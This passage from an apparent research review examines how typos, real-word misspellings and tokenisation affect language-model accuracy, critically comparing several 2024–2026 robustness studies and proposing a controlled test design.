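A dictionary is an imperfect guide to whether an error is visible, as the scale shows. Neither "AGFD" nor "ACFD" is in an ordinary dictionary, so a test builder would probably class the mistake as a non-word error. But "ACFD" doesn't look wrong, so it has the effect of a real-word error. The same is true of errors in many names and product codes, and in nearly all numbers, since almost any string of digits is a possible number. A test that compares the two kinds of error should keep these cases separate.

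Two Vietnamese examples show how much an error's effect depends on context. The same change of accent turns *đấng* ("being") into another valid word, *đáng* ("worthy"), and *Tấm*, the heroine of the tale *Tấm Cám*, into another valid name, *Tám*. Readers judged that the sentence was enough to correct the first error but not the second. Across the collection, the exact characters involved explained only 39% to 58% of the variation in severity.

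#### More real words than chance

Nguyen and Zang also counted how often a misread letter produced another real word. They compared classical programs, which recognise text from the shapes on the page, with general vision-language models, which take in images and text and also predict what text is likely to come next. To estimate how often real words would appear by chance, they misspelt each affected word 20 times with the same number of edits, choosing letters at random in proportion to their frequency in the language.

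| Text | Vision-language models | Chance | Classical programs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, handwritten | 57% | 14% | too few errors | |
| English, printed | 14% | 5% | 18% | 22% |
| English, signs and other scenes | 22% | 12% | 24% | 20% |
| German, printed | 30% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| French, printed | 30% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Vietnamese, printed | 87% | 18% | 25% | 20% |

The classical programs stayed close to chance. The vision-language models produced real words far more often, probably because they favour likely text over an exact copy. A classical program reads "by" as "bv", while a vision-language model writes "has" for "had". (The two groups made their errors in different words, so their chance rates differ too.)

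The Freiburg group's model of scanning errors suits classical text-recognition programs. But to imitate the errors a vision-language model makes when transcribing text, a generator must deliberately produce real-word errors.

#### What the human ratings measure

The rating model also gave higher severities to the letter errors of vision-language models than to those of a classical program, in every language that could be compared except Spanish. Nguyen and Zang acknowledge that this result partly follows from the method, because the scale itself assigns valid words a higher severity level than non-words.

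The human ratings have the same limitation. Four or five fluent readers per language rated 80 to 87 single errors in English, Vietnamese and Chinese, and their average ratings correlated with the model's severities at 0.81, 0.66 and 0.82. But the readers had learned the same five levels beforehand and saw each error marked next to the correct text, so they judged how hard a mistake would be to notice without having to find it themselves. In a better test of human reading, researchers would hide the original text, ask questions about its content and record how long people took. This would show whether people slow down at "laek" and pass over "lane", as the two mechanisms predict.

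### Misspelt instructions

The Japanese test had errors in the questions, but Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, put them in the instructions. They altered four translation prompts but left the source text and language names intact. Six models, most small and all from 2024 or early 2025, then translated 500 passages in each of three language pairs.

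The errors came at set intensities. For spelling errors, the chance of altering a character rose from 0 to 0.4 in ten steps, and for random letters from 0 to 1. Phrasal and informal rewordings had two levels each. Because a step on one scale doesn't match a step on another, the researchers used a small language model to measure how similar each altered prompt was to the original. They then correlated that similarity with the quality of the translations:

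| Change to the prompt | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | "Tranzlate thees" | 0.75 |
| Spelling errors | "Trranslate ti" | 0.49 |
| Informal wording | "Ukrainian version of this pls" | 0.44 |
| Phrasal errors | "Make this text in Ukrainian from Czech" | 0.18 |

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that spelling errors do the most harm and phrasal errors hardly any. But they base this on correlation, which measures how consistently quality falls rather than how far. A steady fall of half a point would give a stronger correlation than an erratic fall of ten points. The similarity scores also depend on a language model that may react differently to non-words and valid words, so two prompts with the same score may not be equally damaged.

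Phrasal errors consist entirely of valid words and can preserve a prompt's meaning, as in "Make this text in Ukrainian", which is still a request for a translation. A real-word spelling error puts in a word with a different meaning, so the low correlation for phrasal errors doesn't show that real-word spelling errors are harmless. The paper's spelling errors include both real-word errors and non-words, with no separate results for each. One altered prompt contains both "Trranslate", a non-word, and "too" for "to", a real-word error.

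The experiment is more useful as a test of how much rich context helps. At the highest intensities, prompts contained strings such as "Reaajaky fgo trormm", which no person could read, yet the models often produced a valid translation. They could identify the task from the names of two languages and a passage in one of them.

Schmidtová and colleagues also read a sample of the outputs and found that the translations changed little. Scores usually fell because the models added other text, such as an introduction, a copy of the prompt or an attempt to correct it. Only GPT-4o mini tended to translate worse. Non-word errors are visibly wrong, and a model that notices one may comment on it, which lowers an automatic score more than it bothers a human user. Real-word errors should prompt fewer comments because they are less visible.

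### When a real-word error changes the right answer

Real-word errors can also break label preservation by changing the correct answer, as one might in this question:

> A shop sold 12 pens on Monday and nine on Tuesday. How many did it sell altogether?

The answer to the original question is 21. The *i* in "nine" lies between *u* and *o* on a keyboard, so hitting the key to its left gives "nune" and hitting the key to its right gives "none". "Nune" is obviously a mistake and almost certainly stands for "nine", so the answer is still 21. "None" leaves the question grammatical and sensible but changes the answer to 12. A model that replies "12" correctly answers the question as written, but it is marked wrong because the answer key still has 21.

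Non-word errors rarely change the correct answer to a question, so this problem makes real-word errors look more harmful than they are. Suppose a model gets 90% of the clean questions right, real-word errors change the correct answer in 5% of them, and the model reads those faithfully. Its score falls by 4.5 points even though it misread nothing. Many of the robustness drops described so far are smaller than that.

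Conversely, a model that has memorised the original question may answer "21" without processing the changed word. Under the old answer key, it is scored as robust, while a model that read the text carefully loses a point.

MulTypo leaves number words such as "nine" unchanged, but no list of protected words can cover every word that might decide an answer. The deciding word is "not" in "Which of these animals is not a mammal?", and it might be "to" or "from" in a question about who owes money to whom. Someone therefore has to read the altered question to tell whether its answer has changed.

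### How FLUKE checks its answers

Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, built such a check into their method. FLUKE makes small changes to test items, from added, missing or swapped letters to negation and dialect. A language model, GPT-4o, makes the changes instead of a rule, but the check would work equally well for a rule-based generator. For four classification tasks, including sentiment analysis and finding names, it had two stages:

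1. Four people compared each altered text with the original and judged whether the change was the intended one and the text still read fluently. Most kinds of change passed in 70% to 90% of cases.
2. People answered the altered item without knowing the original answer. They could also choose "Neutral" or "Not sure", and the researchers rejected items where annotators did so.

The second stage is what a test of real-word errors needs. It leads to one of three decisions, which Otmakhova and colleagues illustrate with items from two further tasks that they checked themselves:

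- **Keep.** One maths problem, rewritten in Singaporean English, still had the same solution.
- **Relabel.** In a class of 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on a school team, and the question is how many students are not. Adding "not" to the first statement changes the answer from 17 to 7.
- **Reject.** A problem asks for the number of blue birds, and "blue" has become "sprat" in one place. Nobody can tell whether a sprat bird is blue.

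The last example also shows how easily the two kinds of error get mixed up. The paper calls "sprat" a non-existing word, but it is a real word for a small fish.

How often the answer changes depends on the edit and the task. Negation changed the answer in 53% of the sentiment items, and swapping two people in a sentence changed it in 82% of the items that asked whom a pronoun referred to. The paper does not report these rates for spelling errors.

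#### Visible errors and changed meanings

To score models on relabelled items, FLUKE counts how many items go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, each judged by its own correct answer. In the notation used earlier for paired items, this is (*b* + *c*)/*n*, not (*b* − *c*)/*n*. The table gives the averages for all the models tested on each task, with about 100 items for each kind of change:

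| Task | Spelling errors | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 0.8% | 12.8% |
| Following instructions | 5.8% | 23.2% |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 5.5% | 24.4% |
| Finding contradictions in dialogue | 4.5% | 30.0% |
| Finding names | 5.0% | 7.4% |

The models coped much better with visibly misspelt words than with fluent sentences whose meaning had been changed by an added "not". This is what one would expect if errors do more harm when nothing in the text signals them, but the comparison is at most indirect evidence about spelling. A negated item is a new question and may simply be harder than the original. It also requires the opposite skill, since the model has to take the "not" literally, whereas with a real-word misspelling it has to infer that a different word was meant.

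#### What checking removes

Relabelled items are of little use in a spelling test, because a model can answer them correctly without detecting any error. It is simplest to drop them along with the rejected items. This removes most of the real-word errors in poor contexts and leaves those that a careful reader can detect.

Robustness tests therefore cannot fairly measure much of the danger of real-word errors. If "none" replaces "nine" in a user's question, the user gets a wrong answer that no reader could have prevented. The most informative test items have a sentence that looks correct by itself, with evidence of the error elsewhere in the text. If the question about the shop went on to mention "the nine pens sold on Tuesday", a careful reader would notice a conflict with "none" that a careless one might miss.

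Otmakhova and colleagues paid 7,233 euros to check the four classification tasks, which yielded about 1,700 items each, or roughly one euro per item.

### A test that varies only whether the result is a word

None of the experiments described here changes only whether the misspelling is a valid word while holding the size of the edit, its position and the importance of the word equal. The keyboard offers a simple way to do it. Some letters have a neighbour on one side that produces a word and a neighbour on the other side that does not:

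| Intended word | Letter replaced | Real-word error | Non-word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| form | *o* | firm | fprm |
| fund | *u* | find | fynd |
| time | *i* | tome | tume |

Both errors in a row change the same letter of the same word by the same operation, and both are plausible slips. A test could use such pairs as follows:

1. Search existing questions for words that have a pair of this kind.
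2. Make four versions of each question: clean, with the real-word error, with the non-word error, and with the word left out.
3. Have people who have not seen the original answer the real-word version. If they give a different answer or can't decide, drop all four versions. Dropping only one would leave the two kinds of error with different questions.
4. Have other people guess the missing word in the version without it. The share who guess correctly measures how rich the context is.
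5. Run the models and compare the two misspelt versions item by item, separately for rich and poor contexts.

The version with the word left out controls for the word's importance. If a model scores as well without the word as with it, misspelling the word can lower the score only by misleading the model, not by hiding information. The Japanese test had no such control, so it can't show whether its homophones replaced words that mattered.

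To detect a difference of 2 points between the two misspelt versions, the standard error should be about 1 point. If exactly one version is answered correctly on 10% of the items, the standard error for *n* paired items is about √(0.10/*n*). Setting this to 0.01 gives *n* = 1,000 for rich contexts and the same number for poor ones.

Such a test would show which kind of error does more harm, but not why, because non-words differ from valid words both in how they are tokenised and in how easy they are to spot as errors. Further items could separate these two causes. Some misspellings, perhaps "teh", are common enough to have their own token in some vocabularies, and some valid words, such as "corm", are rare enough that a tokeniser splits them. If "corm" for "form" did about as much harm as "fprm", fragmented tokens would be the more likely explanation. If models handled single-token misspellings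 as well as clean text, that would also support this explanation.

Nearly all the pairs in this design would unavoidably be short, common words, so the results would provide little evidence about long words, names and technical terms.

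## What typos do to recent models: the GPT-5.4 tests

Most of the models in the experiments so far are small or several years old. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested four small open models, then ran part of the same test on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the results may not hold for the current ones.

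The researchers made three kinds of change to the prompts:

- key errors, which replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("reaspn" for "reason")
- swaps of two neighbouring characters ("porblem" for "problem")
- filler, which adds "um" or "you know" and leaves the other words intact

Each change affected 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words. There were four tasks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (everyday physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a text) and the maths problems of GSM8K. The open models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered 1,000 items per task. The table gives their average score over all four tasks, which was 74% on clean text:

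| Change | 5% of words | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key errors | 66% | 61% | 49% | 38% |
| Swaps | 65% | 58% | 46% | 38% |
| Filler | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |

At the 30% rate, the models scored close to chance on PIQA and HellaSwag. In maths, where guessing rarely helps, their average score fell from 69% to 19% with key errors and 11% with swaps. Filler didn't lower scores at any of the rates tested, so longer prompts alone don't explain the losses.

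### GPT-5.4 on 100 questions per task

Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in two modes. Standard answers directly, while Thinking first works through the problem internally. Both modes saw 100 questions per task, with errors in 10% of the words:

| Task | Standard: clean | Key errors | Swaps | Thinking: clean | Key errors | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88% | 77% | 87% | 89% | 70% | 86% |
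| PIQA | 95% | 79% | 88% | 91% | 83% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | 83% | 77% | 86% | 86% | 63% | 78% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 93% | 82% | 96% | 87% | 73% |
| Average | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

On BoolQ, Standard lost 11 points with key errors but only one with swaps. The uncertainty of the 11-point drop depends on how many answers changed from wrong to right, which the paper doesn't report. If none did, the formula for paired items gives a standard error of 3.1 points, and the true drop could plausibly be from 5 to 17 points. If five did, the standard error is 4.4 points and the range is 2 to 20. The drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The one-point drop with swaps amounts to a single question and could easily be chance.

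The averages cover 400 questions and are more precise. Key errors lowered Thinking's average by 14.7 points and Standard's by 9.3. Each drop has a standard error of about 2 points if three answers per task changed from wrong to right. The gap between the modes is then about twice its own standard error, which is some evidence, though not strong, that thinking made GPT-5.4 more fragile. On PIQA, however, Thinking lost only half as much as Standard. Thinking's average drop from key errors was the largest of any model in the paper, but Llama 3.1 8B's was within 0.2 points of it. GPT-4o lost 8.0 points.

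These calculations don't account for chance in which words the generator changed. In a separate run where GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning, it solved 42% of the clean maths problems and 50% of the ones with key errors, which shows how noisy samples of 100 can be.

#### Swapped digits

Zhu and colleagues report that maths was the most vulnerable task for the GPT models too, but this holds only for swaps. With key errors, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Standard lost less in maths than in any other task.

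The likely reason is that a swap can change a number, such as 48 to 84, and with it the right answer. In the researchers' own data, of the problems that the open models had solved in their clean form, they got 77% wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't.

Suppose a typical problem has two numbers that a swap would alter, each with a 10% chance of being swapped. Then 19% of the problems would have a changed number. GPT-5.4 lost 15 points with swaps in Standard mode and 23 in Thinking mode, so incorrect reference answers could account for most of the loss. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, shows the same pattern, losing 13 points in maths with swaps and one with key errors. This would make sense if the key errors changed only letters, which the paper doesn't specify.

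### Attention diversion

Zhu and colleagues propose a mechanism they call attention diversion to explain the losses. A language model processes each token by drawing on other tokens in the text. Its attention weights set how much it draws on each one, and they add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less for the rest. They suggest that the model gives too much attention to the fragments of a misspelt word and too little to the words that determine the answer.

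The researchers measured the share of attention that went to misspelt tokens. In one maths problem, key errors increased the number of tokens from 48 to 63. The fragments received 67% of the attention in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

That example is far from typical. At the 10% rate, the fragments received on average 8% of Llama's attention with key errors and 10% with swaps, no more than the share of words with an error. Only Qwen's figures, 24% with key errors and 31% with swaps, were clearly above that share. More diverted attention also did not mean a larger drop in score. Llama diverted more attention on BoolQ than in maths, but swaps lowered its score by 8 points on BoolQ and 28 in maths.

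#### Restoring attention and content separately

For a more direct test, the researchers gave each open model 100 maths problems with swaps and replaced parts of its internal computation with the values from the clean text. They restored the attention weights, the content of the tokens, or both. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy came back, with negative numbers where the model did even worse:

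| Restored | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Content only | 56% | 25% | −27% | 21% |
| Both | 71% | 54% | 45% | −50% |

(Qwen's percentages are the least reliable, because it had lost the least accuracy.)

Correcting the misdirected attention made all four models worse, significantly so in three, which suggests that it isn't the main problem. In another experiment, reducing the attention to unusual tokens lowered Llama's maths score by up to 31 points. The models apparently need to attend to the fragments to work out the intended word. Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos damage attention and content together and that neither can be repaired alone. This fits the table better than the simple version of the hypothesis does. But restoring both comes close to giving the model the clean text, including the original value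 of any number that a swap had changed.

#### Is fragmentation the cause?

The claim that broken tokens cause the losses rests partly on a comparison using 500 maths problems. Llama scored 69.4% on clean text, 66.2% with neutral words added, 64.2% with key errors and 68.2% with swaps. All three altered versions had the same average length. The two-point gap between added words and key errors could be chance. Swaps broke up as many tokens as key errors but lowered the score less than the added words did.

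Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that swaps don't fit, and rely instead on a statistical analysis of 4,160 answers. Fragmentation was the best predictor of which answers went wrong, even after they controlled for length. But the analysis pools all four error rates, and a text with more fragments usually has more misspelt words.

In this comparison, key errors at 10% lowered Llama's maths score by 5 points, but they lowered it by 18 in the main experiment and by 16 and 38 in two smaller ones. The samples and prompts differed, but with 500 and 1,000 problems, the gap between 5 and 18 points is too large to be chance. Something else in the set-up must have a large effect, so the 10% label is a poor guide to how hard the test is.

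Llama 3.3 solved 95% of the maths problems on clean text, 91% with imitated scanning errors and 79% with swaps, even though the scanning errors broke up more tokens than the swaps did. The researchers suggest that scanning errors leave more familiar fragments, but the numbers staying legible could also explain the difference. With homophones, which are real-word errors, the model solved 93%. By the paper's measure, homophones introduced no new tokens even at a 20% rate, so the generator may have changed very few words.

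#### Failed repairs

One program tried to correct the prompts by replacing misspelt words with similar dictionary words. It restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time, but did not significantly improve accuracy in any of eight conditions. Zhu and colleagues argue that a wrong dictionary word does more harm than a non-word fragment, because nothing marks it as an error. This agrees with the earlier calculation for "lane" and "lake". But a spelling corrector also can't recover a swapped number, which alone might explain the failure in maths.

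Asking Llama to correct its own prompt was much riskier. Its BoolQ score fell from 73% to 13% because it rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

### Typo neurons, typo heads and tokenisers

A misspelling changes the letters and breaks up the token. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues separated these effects in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (February 2025). They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". Each definition had three versions: clean, with a typo ("youneg"), and correctly spelt but cut into as many tokens as the typo version ("y" and "oung").

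They then looked for neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, that were more active with the typo than in either of the other versions. They called the top 0.5% typo neurons and switched them off in three sizes of Gemma 2. All the definitions were ones that the model had got right in their clean form, so the clean scores start at 100%:

| Model | Clean | Clean, neurons off | One typo | One typo, neurons off |
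|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 96% | 95% | 91% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons changed no score by more than 3 points, so the typo neurons do matter. But switching them off lowered scores on clean text at least as much as on misspelt text, which suggests that they help the model read text in general. Tsuji and colleagues also point out that the method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

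They also examined attention heads, the units that set the attention weights. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention more evenly over the text than they did without typos. This doesn't rule out the idea that fragments capture attention, which rests on a different measurement. A model could attend to a fragment and also search the rest of the sentence for clues to the word. In the two larger Gemma models, switching off these heads did less damage than switching off random ones, so they probably aren't essential.

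*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, June 2026) provides further evidence that broken tokens are only part of the problem. It reports that models partly tolerate unusual splits of correctly spelt text, and that OLMo 2 7B became more tolerant during training, improving sharply when it learned to follow instructions. *Broken Tokens?* had found much the same.

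#### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenisers

For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same design, training sources and starting values but different tokenisers. One used ByT5's tokeniser, which represents text as single bytes, so a typo can't break a familiar word into strange pieces. If this fragmentation were the main cause of harm, that model should have been almost immune to typos.

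The table shows how much of their clean accuracy the models lost in English. "Noise" includes typos, scanning errors, wrong spaces and look-alike characters.

| Tokeniser | Spelling and grammar errors | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 4% | 14% |
| TokenMonster | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all 14 | 11% | 15% |
| Aya | 14% | 19% |
| Tekken | 18% | 14% |

Splitting text into single bytes helped a lot with spelling and grammar errors but hardly at all with noise. TokenMonster, which tends to split a given word the same way wherever it appears, did better with noise. These differences are based on few questions, since the general part of the benchmark has only 40 in each language. Altıntaş and colleagues also chose questions that most of the models answered correctly, so scores were likely to fall somewhat on any altered version.

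They conclude that the tokeniser matters more than size, because three models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%. But noise, which includes typos, was the only category in which size made a difference, so the experiment doesn't contradict the evidence that larger models cope better with typos.

### Evidence that models are robust

*Robustness of LLMs to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) concluded that generative language models are quite robust to common errors. The researchers altered texts in one to five ways, including typos, split words and deleted words. They then compared the embeddings of the clean and altered versions, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each text. For an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity on film reviews was 98% after one kind of change and 94% after five. For LLaMA, it was 83% and 70% on the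 reviews, and 11% or less on single sentences by learners of English.

High similarity does not guarantee correct answers. Singh and colleagues also give no figure for unrelated texts, so it is hard to judge how high 94% is. Some of their changes replaced words with their opposites, and in those cases high similarity means that the model missed a change in meaning, not that it is robust. Their test of error correction is more convincing. Three annotators preferred GPT-4's corrections to human ones in 73% of cases in one collection and 68% in another, which suggests that GPT-4 could read the faulty sentences well.

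Kodavali and Singh (September 2026) reported mixed results in *LANTERN* for 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They added typos to 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions and left the answer options unchanged. Typos lowered scores by up to 10.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, two small Gemma models scored slightly higher with typos than without. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed no clear trend.

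Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of GPQA outweighs the effect of the typos. A simpler explanation is that models of this size often do little better than chance on such questions, so their scores have little room to fall. We can't infer anything about robustness from a gain of a point or two on such a test.

The best evidence for robustness comes from GPT-5.2. In April 2026, *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* reported that MulTypo's errors lowered the model's MMLU score by only 0.8 points at a 10% error rate, from 85.7% to 84.9%, and by only 4.9 points at a 70% rate.

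### Why the results disagree

The GPT-5.4 tests did not include MMLU, but both studies used HellaSwag and GSM8K. In the April study, typos lowered HellaSwag scores by only about 3 points in all four models, and the strongest models lost 5 to 7 points on GSM8K at a 70% typo rate. At a 10% rate, GPT-5.4 lost 6 or 23 points on HellaSwag with key errors and 15 or 23 on GSM8K with swaps, depending on the mode. The later model is unlikely to be that much worse, and the tasks were the same, so the difference must come mainly from how the researchers built and ran the tests.

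The difference between generators probably explains much of the gap in maths, because MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged while swaps can alter them. MulTypo's typos may also be easier to read because they tend to fall in longer words and on later letters.

None of this easily explains Thinking's loss of 23 points on HellaSwag, which is too large to be chance even with 100 questions. Zhu and colleagues don't say whether the answer options stayed clean. If the options were misspelt too, the model had to choose between several misspelt texts. The scoring may also have contributed if replies lost marks for commenting on the errors, as they did in Schmidtová and colleagues' translation test. The quickest way to find out would be to read the 23 or more answers that went from right to wrong.

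The drop in score also depends on the task, even with the same model and generator. At the 70% rate, GPT-5.2 lost 25.5 points on IFEval, which checks by rule whether a reply follows exact instructions, but only 0.9 on AlpacaFarm, where another model compares the reply with a reference answer. A single misread word can make a reply fail one of IFEval's rules, but the judging model in AlpacaFarm may still prefer that reply overall.

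The evidence suggests that strong recent models lose little accuracy from realistic typos at natural rates when the answer key stays correct. The large drops for GPT-5.4 are a reason to check that conclusion with more questions and with numbers protected from typos, but not yet a reason to reject it.

### What an average hides

#### Typos in second-language English

A small average drop on standard English may not apply to people who write it as a second language. The April study used a program to rewrite MMLU questions as beginners with eight different first languages might write them, and then added typos. GPT-5.2 scored as follows:

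| English | No typos | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% | 80.8% |
| French speaker | 73.7% | 73.1% | 70.9% | 68.3% |
| Arabic speaker | 68.8% | 68.4% | 66.6% | 64.1% |

The rewriting did far more harm than the typos. Some of this harm may come from the test itself, because simplifying an exam question to a beginner's level can remove details needed to answer it.

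Averaged over the eight languages, the rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score by 15.3 points, typos at 70% lowered it by 4.9, and both together lowered it by 19.7, only half a point less than the sum of the separate effects. The paper reports a difference of about 11 points, which the scores it prints don't support. In MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the combination did more harm to GPT-5.2 than the sum.

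*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) explains why such differences between users matter. Legal test sets contain questions experts have already put in order, while people without a lawyer may leave out facts, bury them in a long story and make typing errors. A high score on the clean questions is therefore much better evidence of how well a model might serve lawyers than of how well it would serve people who can't afford one.

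#### Confident decisions that one typo can change

An average also doesn't show how vulnerable individual items are. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, October 2026) tested specialised decision models rather than chatbots. These models choose from a list of options and give a probability for each. Their task was to identify the purpose of short requests to a voice assistant.

After Laya was trained on the Portuguese version of the task, random typos in 10% of the words lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 94.4%. Brom then searched for the most damaging typo in each of 200 requests. A single typo changed 27.5% of the decisions, and three typos changed 77.5%. In an English example, "open temprature" changed the decision from a weather query to playing music.

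Among the decisions that changed, the model's median probability for its original choice had been 0.9999, so a high probability on clean text doesn't mean that a typo won't change the decision. Because the test searched for the worst typo, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary typing causes such failures.

Even a small average drop in accuracy can matter if software acts on the model's confidence. Brom used clean requests to set confidence thresholds above which at least 95% of decisions would be right. A mixture of typos, reordered words and missing punctuation lowered the accuracy of Jev, a proprietary model, by only 1.3 points in English. Yet in 75% of the trials, fewer than 95% of the decisions above the threshold were then right.

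Adding errors to half of Laya's training examples recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost in Portuguese because of this mixture, with no measurable loss on clean text.
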